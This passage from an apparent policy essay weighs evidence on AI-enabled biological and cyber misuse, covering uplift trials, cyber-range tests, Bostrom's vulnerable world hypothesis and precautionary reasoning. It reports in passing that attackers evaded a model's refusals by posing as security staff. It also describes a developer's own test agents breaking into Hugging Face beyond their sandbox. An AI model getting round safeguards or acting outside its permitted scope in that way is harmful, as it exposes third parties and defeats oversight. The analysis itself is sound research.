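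In 2023 the case for restriction rested largely on scenarios. Anderljung and Hazell warned that AI built for scientific research could design pathogens more destructive than any known. They also cited a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to find over 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. This frightening number is a count of molecules that a computer predicted would be toxic.

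Capability tests have since become much more demanding. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) three kinds of biological work on a computer, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. The researchers also ran some of one model's code on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the intended sequence. This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show whether somebody without training or a laboratory could do anything dangerous with them.

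The grades rank evidence by how directly it bears on harm, not by how recent it is, so a year-old trial may be a worse guide to today's models than last month's capability test. Another drawback is that evidence can earn the top grade only after people have been harmed.

### What a model adds to existing risk

Evidence of risk, however strong, can mislead if it doesn't account for what people could already do without the system. A model that explains how a disease spreads may only be repeating what is in an encyclopedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes assessing marginal risk, the risk that access to a capability adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The paper is about models with open weights, but its method applies to any form of access.

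The framework has six steps, illustrated with the example of software that looks for security flaws. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker and a state have different means. The second step is to establish how much risk exists without the new models. In the example, attackers had already used automated tools for years. The third is to examine existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws, and the fourth is to look for evidence that the models increase the risk. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the same models, and finally writes down the uncertainties and assumptions.

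Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not call them wrong. The method can also count against openness. In 2024 it gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable one for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images had already harmed people, and the software to make them could run on a phone.

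The conclusion about flaw-finding is now out of date. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The sixth step recorded both assumptions, so a reader in 2026 knows what to recheck.

As its inventors acknowledge, the method also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Choosing a baseline is difficult too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection describes a small trial that tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to withhold Beam. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, ten small increases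 in risk can add up to a large one that no single evaluation reveals. Measuring how much danger AI as a whole has added requires continuing to compare new models with the tools people had before any AI models existed.

Many developers make neither comparison. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools.

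### What beginners achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on biology. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five laboratory tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

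The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, and the difference was not significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, but even that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

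Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied a person's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They estimated a probability of about 86 percent that AI helped at all. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage, which also suggests a modest benefit. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

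This null result is strong evidence against the popular fear that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist within weeks. It also makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it can't show that there was no effect. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

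The trial is also weak evidence about newer models, or about people who are better at using them. The participants had four hours of training in AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Averages may be the wrong thing to measure, because a biological attack needs only one capable person or group. A trial of 153 volunteers can't show much about the most talented one in a million.

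Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in a real attack. The researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and let participants do the tasks separately. Nobody had to hide from the police. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The results also don't show that a beginner who passed all five tasks could complete a project alone.

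### Better results at a desk

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been measured on four of the test sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of the participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information.

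Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025, so the gap between their results probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argued in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to put into words, as well as knowledge. The laboratory trial didn't test whether participants could obtain the materials or equipment, because the organisers provided them. A fourfold improvement in answering questions therefore doesn't imply a fourfold increase in danger, but it would matter a great deal to somebody who already had the practical skills and lacked only the knowledge.

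In a larger trial, reported in July 2026 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some planned with an unreleased model, some planned with only internet search, and others planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

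Only the radiological plans passed that test, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in at least 19 percent of the assisted plans in every field. Good instruction evidently did not always produce a much better plan, which is a reason to distrust capability tests as a measure of danger. The bar for material uplift was high, so smaller effects are still possible where the plans did not reach it. Amazon ran the study on a model before release, added safeguards, and reported that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have happened.

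### When the user is already an expert

All of these trials tested people with little training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If that is right, the null result in the laboratory is little evidence about the people who should worry us most.

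Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mainly concerns such people. Both names refer to one underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

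Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it admits that this is hard to say with full confidence. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thinks the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The exercise that pointed most strongly towards CB-2 was peaceful. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such a plan would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

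That result is remarkable, but it comes from a very small group. Every team had the model, so nobody measured how long the work would take without it, and one strong or weak team could have reversed the ranking. Another trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, which is also too few for a firm conclusion. Anthropic also reports weaknesses that matter for new weapons. The model was poor at open-ended invention, and it stated some made-up quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

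A company that tests its own product has reasons to make it look powerful and reasons to make it look safe. This finding led Anthropic to make its own product less useful by blocking advanced biology in the version it sells to everyone. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but the samples are still small.

The system card and the laboratory trial don't contradict each other, because the trial tested beginners doing laboratory work with older models, while Anthropic's strongest claims are about trained teams using a newer model at the planning stage. Nobody has published a large controlled trial of skilled people using a 2026 model in a real laboratory.

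### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers can get strong evidence about cyberattacks more easily, because they can build an isolated network and let a model attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two such networks, known as cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

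AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the newer version's improvement from three to six could be luck, but it also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no earlier model had finished.

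AISI also tracks how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. The figures for the newest models are uncertain because only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

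The ranges were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it already had network access when each attack began. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In terms of the five grades, these are capability tests. They measured the model alone and didn't compare attackers who had it with attackers who had other tools. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that freely available programs have been "superhuman" at detecting flaws for years, and ask whether the further gains from language models justify extraordinary measures. Detecting flaws is only part of what the new models do. A fuzzer can crash a program, but somebody still has to turn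 the crash into an attack and then work through a network step by step. Mythos Preview did both, which suggests that it adds more over older tools than a comparison of flaw-finding alone would show.

Capability tests also measure something closer to real harm in computing than in biology. A working exploit is already what an attacker uses, while someone with a plan for making a biological virus still has much to do before they have one. The largest remaining uncertainty about cyber harm is how much defenders do to prevent it.

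### People who have used AI to attack

Criminals and spies have already used AI in cyberattacks. In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000.

Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the same tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got past its refusals by posing as employees of a security firm, people much like the technician. The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers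 down, such as reporting login details that did not work.

These cases reach the top two grades of evidence, but they do not establish the marginal risk. Extortionists and state hackers were breaking into hospitals and ministries long before language models existed. The AI seems to have let fewer people do more, but there is no comparison group to show how much more. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account, because it holds the logs. The cases do show that some customers will misuse a capable model, since they did so with products on general sale months before Mythos Preview appeared.

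### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, acting during a company test of their cyber abilities rather than for a malicious customer. OpenAI described the incident in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

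Limits on users would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. They would still have been running there if the company had checked every customer's identity, refused every suspicious request or kept the model off the market. Preventing such a harm takes secure test environments, close monitoring and somebody with the authority to stop a run. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of containment, so it does not support a rule that keeps a model from customers such as the technician.

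The incident still bears on access because it shows that AI agents can break into a real organisation, which tests on AISI's undefended ranges could not show. It also raises the possibility that an honest customer's agents might do something similar by accident. That would be a reason to limit what agents may do unsupervised, whoever runs them, but it gives little support to vetting people for bad intentions. Availability, in Sunstein's sense, makes this distinction easy to miss, because a vivid break-in will come to mind whenever anyone mentions AI and hacking.

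### How speculative each threat is

Here, a threat is speculative if estimates of its probability rest on models, tests or analogy rather than a record of such harms. Every form of AI-enabled biological misuse remains speculative, since no publicly known biological attack has depended on help from AI, but the evidence is weaker for some forms than for others.

The fear that AI will enable complete beginners to make biological weapons has been tested the most fairly, and the result gives it only modest support, as does the newer planning trial. Neither trial rules out a different answer with better models, so the result may soon be out of date, and a government that relies on it should pay for the trial to be repeated. The danger from trained and well-funded teams is more plausible but much less well tested. The evidence for it comes from a few small exercises, nearly all run by the company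 that built the model. These exercises justify taking the danger seriously and running larger independent trials, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability that Feinberg's weighing requires.

People have already used AI for extortion, theft and espionage against poorly defended organisations, so these forms of cyber misuse are no longer speculative. Models have since become much better at them. It is still uncertain how much of the damage would have happened without AI. The threat of customers using AI to attack well-defended systems is partly speculative, because the evidence consists of capability tests without defenders and one break-in by a developer's own agents. A cyberattack that brings down a whole country's essential services is still hypothetical.

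The danger to the technician's hospital is among the least speculative. Healthcare providers were among the victims of the 2025 extortion campaign, and a small hospital's network probably resembles AISI's undefended range more than it resembles a bank's network. This is evidence that such models should be kept away from criminals, and also that the technician needs one.

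## The argument from catastrophe and the precautionary principle

A legislature can weigh the danger to a small hospital by looking at past attacks on hospitals, but it has no such record for an epidemic engineered with the help of AI. Defenders of restriction argue that this lack of precedent is a poor reason to leave the capability openly available. If one misuser could kill millions of people, even a very small chance of that may outweigh large everyday benefits, and a government that waits for proof of the danger may not act until after the disaster.

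The argument extends Feinberg's maxim that the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibition. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an attack that kills ten million people is, on average, as bad as a thousand certain deaths. A government that knew a product would kill a thousand people a year would at least ask what the public gained from it.

The number of users matters as much as the size of the harm. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of being both willing and able to cause the catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them is dangerous is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a vetted group of a thousand people has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a dangerous person, while a group of a million users has a 63 percent chance, even though each user is no more likely to be dangerous. LaFollette made a similar point about drunk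 drivers, but the harm they cause accumulates over many crashes, whereas one dangerous user is enough to cause the catastrophe.

The usual responses to misuse also stop working. Legislators can adjust a speed limit after counting the crashes, but a severe enough epidemic may leave no survivors for a new law to protect. Mill's register of poison buyers would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

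### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than especially careful technology policy.

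Bostrom's main example imagines that nuclear weapons were easy to make. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't know how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes that it had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not then have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Civilisation collapses in one version of Bostrom's scenario, and in the more optimistic version it survives without glass or electricity, under constant police raids.

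Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

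The default condition is roughly the world as it is. States can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. They also can't reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests conflict. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

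The vulnerability that matters here, which he calls Type-1, is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success anywhere would cause devastation. Some of the other vulnerabilities he describes, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, have little to do with access.

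Bostrom thinks highly of access restrictions for lesser threats, but they fail when the ingredients are already widely available. Changing people's motives is not very promising either. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one member of that group or thousands.

That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate whatever looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would also require strong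 global governance, because an attack could start in any country that declined to watch its citizens.

### How far Bostrom's conclusion goes

Bostrom stops short of recommending such a system, though people sometimes cite the paper as a recommendation to build one. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a vulnerable world would need far greater powers of policing and global governance to have a *general* ability to protect itself. This gives a pro tanto reason to develop those powers, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not settle whether the powers would be desirable all things considered.

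He also says that his brief treatment of the drawbacks doesn't mean they are weak. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority police every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, since no other state would be left to show that people could live differently.

Bostrom's argument about timing is a stronger objection to waiting. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. The state would then have days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this creates what he calls turnkey totalitarianism, and he quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that a system of home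 cameras activated only by warrant would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for a later government. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's activation.

The Panopticon would be extreme on at least the first two of the three factors that make a restriction illiberal, because it acts on predictions and burdens everyone on Earth. Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. He mentions background checks for staff in some laboratories and identity checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers. He also suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that people would not buy their own synthesis machines. That arrangement resembles a hosted AI model with trusted access. He warns that such measures would cover only some scenarios and might not last.

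His threshold also limits what the hypothesis can justify today. An extortion campaign that shut down hundreds of hospitals would be terrible, but it would come nowhere near killing 15 percent of humanity. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to defend withholding a flaw-finding model from the technician has to explain how software attacks could halve the world economy for a decade. A pathogen could more plausibly reach the threshold, although the 2025 laboratory trial gave little evidence that AI had made one easy to produce.

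### Whether ruin could be easy

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the technologies that Bostrom fears "recipes for ruin". These are simple, cheap instructions for immense destruction that nobody could effectively govern. The rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. In his experience, many people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly view is correct and avoid the question.

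Nielsen doesn't think anyone can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop and matters most before a test has occurred. But he thinks history can make it more or less plausible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without twentieth-century physics, it seems absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

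Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coating that keeps it from reacting. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spreads across the sand. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could exist for ages without suspecting that a simple means of destruction was within reach.

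Nielsen answers the objection that anything so easy would already have happened by accident. He argues that accidents explore only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject knows where to look. If he is right, an AI system that improves scientific understanding could make such recipes easier to find, even if nobody designs it to make weapons.

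These examples are a good reason not to be certain that the world is friendly, but they don't provide a probability, and the strength of Bostrom's reason for surveillance depends on one. Nielsen also points out that a recipe's danger depends on the surroundings as well as on physics. A pathogen is less dangerous to a population whose immune systems can fight it, and a fire is less dangerous in a city with firefighters. Access to materials can be another barrier. In Nielsen's account, Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who had the plutonium, but governments control plutonium, so knowing the design has not been enough. Knowledge supplied by an AI system would be most dangerous where the materials are easy to get.

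Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's surveillance and suspects there are other ways out, but he doesn't dismiss it. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while giving strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. He has some hope because most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, so their designers left obvious improvements untried. He has no design yet, so this is a research proposal, not a defence of any system a government could build now.

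### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

Many laws refer to precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the idea as "better safe than sorry" and gives asbestos as an example of what happens without it. Regulators disregarded the danger because scientists had not yet proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

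In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that a precautionary principle has three parts, each of which can vary. The damage condition specifies how bad the feared effect must be. The knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the effect. The remedy can be anything from more research to a ban.

A weak version of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. As quoted by Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, it provides that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If the same principle applied to AI, a developer could not oppose every safeguard just because no model has yet helped anyone cause an epidemic. The principle would readily support incident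 reports, tests before release or a filter on the most dangerous biology. It could also support a broader restriction, but someone would first have to show that its benefits justified its burdens, so this version preserves the presumption of liberty.

A strong version of the precautionary principle requires precaution whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. This reverses the presumption of liberty. A developer would have to show that its flaw-finding model was safe before selling it, and no test can show that none of a million customers will ever use it to attack a hospital. The technician would probably not get access to the model at all. Applied consistently, the rule would also have kept fuzzers and much of the other software that security workers use off the market.

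One version of the precautionary principle requires a demanding remedy, but only for the worst harms. In an extreme form that Manson called the Catastrophe Principle, the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. This would justify almost any restriction, including a ban on open weights, on an AI system that might conceivably help with a biological weapon.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) suggests a more careful form of the argument. Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, was a poor rule in general. But he considered it reasonable when the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes under the other options.

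Detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's conditions. Nobody can state the odds of misuse, very few people need the help, and the worst outcome is intolerable. Help with finding security flaws fails the second condition, because the technician and her patients have a great deal to gain from it. So a catastrophe-only principle with these conditions could justify filters on high-risk biology in a model sold to the public without justifying equally strict limits on security work. Even for biology, the argument works only if the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum.

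### Disasters on both sides

Manson objects that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, anyone can defeat the precaution by inventing another disaster. Suppose a government withholds flaw-finding models because someone might use one to wreck the power grid. An opponent can answer that the ban might leave thousands of flaws unrepaired, that a hostile state might find them, and that the resulting blackout might start a nuclear war. The Catastrophe Principle would then require both the ban and its repeal. A familiar reply to Pascal's wager is similar. The wager advises people to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and the reply is that some other god might reward unbelief, so the same argument supports unbelief equally well.

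Expected-value reasoning has a similar weakness. However small the probability of a catastrophe, someone can imagine a loss large enough to outweigh any benefit, so the most extreme scenario would always decide the matter. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines Martin Peterson's more formal objection, from 2006, that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so can't serve as a decision rule. An absolute version of the principle might fail because, if avoiding catastrophe always comes first, no benefit could justify raising its probability by even one in a trillion, and even ordinary activities would be hard to justify.

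Defenders can answer by requiring a credible mechanism and at least some evidence for each step. The engineered disease scenario meets this requirement better than the one in which a blackout starts a war, because biologists understand how epidemics spread, and Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological weapons. But defenders who answer this way give up the claim that catastrophe is too serious to wait for evidence. They are now claiming that a government should act on less evidence than usual, and the government still has to decide how much less.

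Restriction also carries a credible risk of catastrophe. A government that can decide who may use the most powerful tools, and watch how they use them, could turn those powers against its opponents and make itself very hard to remove. Many twentieth-century states killed their own people, millions in total, and this is firmer evidence than anyone has for AI-enabled epidemics, although those states did far more than restrict access to a technology. The risk grows with the severity of the restriction. A filter on biology questions adds very little, while the Panopticon would add a great deal. A maximin rule therefore doesn't automatically favour restriction, because the worst outcome is intolerable with or without it.

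In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people Bostrom fears, the "apocalyptic residual", so surveillance meant to stop such people might produce more of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. The hypothesis is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. Ćirković suggests reducing the influence of totalitarian movements and trying to map dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, and he presents both proposals mainly as additions to Bostrom's framework. The map would be very useful if researchers could make it, but an attacker who obtained it could use it too.

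### Growth as protection

Other critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis object to its image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, because the danger of one invention depends on which others already exist. Cheap vaccines and better protective masks would make an engineered virus less deadly, and a richer society can afford more of both. On this view, restricting research may delay the remedy along with the threat. A ban may also stop peaceful firms while hostile governments ignore it.

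These critics add that faster progress can shorten the period of danger. If a threat arrives ten years before its remedy at the present pace, then doubling the pace of all research cuts the gap to five years. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out work that doesn't speed up with research. Defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and courts and legislatures don't speed up when laboratories do. An attacker needs to use a pathogen only once, so a remedy invented on the same day as the threat could still arrive too late.

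Bostrom accepts part of the critics' case. He thinks that stopping technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. This is easier when the dangerous and protective technologies are separate. Monitoring for disease outbreaks is almost purely protective, so speeding it up should be uncontroversial. But a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the only way to favour defence is to influence who gets the model first.

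### The freedom of people not yet born

Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that the usual liberal picture of a conflict between freedom now and safety later leaves out the freedom of people who will live later. He defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions and policy and that we should often give particular attention to how much of it people will have in the distant future. He uses "freedom" to mean the options a person is actually able to take, so a survivor of a collapsed civilisation would have very little of it, even if no official interfered with her.

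Schmidt mentions a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court against the government's climate legislation. The court held that the legislation violated the constitution's protection of freedom across time because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions to the future. People would have been free to emit now, but their successors would have faced much harsher limits. A defender of AI restrictions could similarly argue that a modest rule today may prevent an emergency regime after an attack. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

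Concern for future freedom also counts against harsh restrictions, because a regime that nobody can remove would take options away from every later generation. Schmidt thinks his view can justify some limits on present freedom, as in climate policy, but probably avoids excessive sacrifices, since what protects freedom in the long run usually protects it in the short run too. This reasoning applies much better to a temporary limit under outside review than to a surveillance system kept ready for emergencies. It is less helpful when long-run and short-run freedom conflict, as they might during a fast-moving biological threat.

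### A comparison of expected losses

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the considerations fit together. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow open sale of a new biology model or restrict it to vetted users. Open sale would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone causes an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Vetting would remove 60 percent of that added risk. The rest would remain because of thieves, impostors and vetted users who turn out to be dangerous.

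Vetting also does harm. Some researchers can't get the model, which slows progress on treatments and leads to 300 deaths a year. Vetting also adds a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that whoever controls access will use that control to entrench a tyranny. In this example, we count that tyranny as equivalent to 10 million deaths. This is a crude measure of lost freedom, but leaving it out would give lost freedom no weight.

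| Expected loss per year, in deaths or their equivalent | Open sale | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 400 |
| Lost benefits | 0 | 300 |
| Abuse of control | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

Vetting is the better policy if the misuse it prevents exceeds the benefits it destroys plus the abuse it makes possible. Here those totals are 600 and 400 lives, so vetting is better by 200. This result is fragile. With the other inputs unchanged, open sale becomes better if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 15,000, if vetting prevents less than 40 percent of misuse, if the lost benefits exceed 500 lives, or if the added chance of tyranny is above 3 in 100,000.

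Researchers could estimate some of these inputs fairly well by testing how often impostors get through vetting and asking rejected applicants what work they had to abandon. The chance of a catastrophic epidemic is much harder to estimate, and informed people might differ about it by a factor of ten in either direction. If it is 1 in 1,000, vetting prevents 6,000 expected deaths, and its benefits easily exceed its harms. If it is 1 in 100,000, vetting prevents only 60, which is less than the harm from lost treatments alone. The chance of entrenched tyranny is just as uncertain, so a confident verdict from this kind of calculation probably depends on an overconfident estimate of one of these two probabilities.

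The entries would be different for a flaw-finding model. The worst plausible attack would probably kill far fewer people, and the lost benefits would be larger relative to the misuse, because people like the technician would have used the model to prevent the same attacks. The sum would then more easily favour open sale, though a short delay to let software makers repair the worst flaws first would also sacrifice much less of the benefit than permanent exclusion.

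Counting future generations can reverse the result again. Suppose that the world would recover from the epidemic but that the tyranny would last for centuries, making its harm a hundred times greater. The expected loss from abuse rises from 100 to 10,000, and open sale becomes much better than vetting. If the epidemic would also do a hundred times as much damage, because civilisation would never recover, the total expected losses become 100,000 for open sale and 50,300 for vetting, so vetting is better. The 300 lives lost to slower research hardly affect either result. When the distant future counts for this much, the choice depends almost entirely on how likely each disaster is and whether people could recover from it.

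## Proportionality: the four-part test and its arithmetic

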